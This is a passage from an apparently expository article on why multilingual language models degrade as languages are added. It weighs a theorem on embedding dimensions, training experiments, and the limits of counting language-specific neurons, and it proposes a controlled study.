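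The proof shows that suitable vectors exist, but not how many parameters a network needs to compute them. A model still has to learn that "chien", "perro" and "Hund" all mean "dog". As a rough illustration, suppose a language has 20,000 words, each standing for one of 20,000 concepts. Specifying one concept takes about 14 bits, so the whole list takes about 290,000 bits. A hundred languages with unrelated words would need a hundred times as much, plus the information for each language's grammar. Shared words and similar grammar reduce the total, but it still grows roughly in proportion to the number of languages, even though the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically.

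Bafna and colleagues also assume that all languages express the same set of concepts, and note that concepts particular to one language would need more dimensions. Their definition of a perfect space suits searching for similar texts better than predicting the next word. The theorem rules out the version of the capacity account in which a model runs out of directions for telling languages apart, but not the version in which it runs out of parameters.

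The researchers also trained four-layer models on 10 to 100 languages in eight set-ups. They kept the total text fixed or let it grow, gave the languages equal or realistic shares, and tested either all the languages or the same ten each time. The structure of the vectors clearly deteriorated in four set-ups. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of text. For example, when the total text grew and the shares were realistic, quality on the ten original languages stayed about level. In these experiments, the loss of text seems to have mattered more than the number of languages. But the models trained on relatively little text, so they may not have come close to using up their parameters.

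### What neuron counts can show

Counts of language-specific neurons might seem to measure directly how much capacity each language uses. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues assigned about 5,500 of the 2.29 million neurons to each language other than English. If 100 languages each had that many neurons with no overlap, they would take up 24% of the total, and the model would seem to be far from its limit.

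The calculation doesn't work, because LAPE's 1% cut-off fixes the total number of neurons selected. Applied to 100 languages, LAPE would again select about 23,000 neurons. If each neuron still belonged to 1.5 languages on average, each language would have about 345. The number per language would have fallen by 94% without any change in the model.

LAPE found fewer French neurons in Llama-3.1-8B when researchers compared more languages. With a 1% cut-off, it found 822 in a comparison of seven languages, but only 269 in the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, which compared 21. The two studies used different texts, which may explain some of the difference.

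Even a better count of neurons would not measure capacity, because one neuron can have several uses and languages share many neurons. The number of neurons specific to a language could fall because the model is short of capacity, or because it has learned to share more between languages.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring how languages divide a model's parameters. They took a trained two-language model and identified which groups of parameters the model could do without in each language. The results for the two languages agreed more in the lower layers than in the upper ones, and more in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Most of the groups that mattered least for Arabic were useful for English. This shows that some parameters serve mainly one language, but not how the division changes with 10 or 100 languages. The routing measurements of Dag and colleagues cover an increase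 from 12 to 200 languages, but they concern whole experts and show no consistent trend.

No published study seems to have tracked how language-specific neurons change as developers add languages to otherwise identical models. Such a study would need to keep the amount of text per language constant, compare the same few languages each time, and select neurons by a fixed score cutoff instead of a fixed percentage. It would also need models of at least two sizes. If competition for neurons causes the curse, adding languages should reduce each language's available neurons more in the small model than in the large one, and the languages that lose the most neurons should also lose the most performance.
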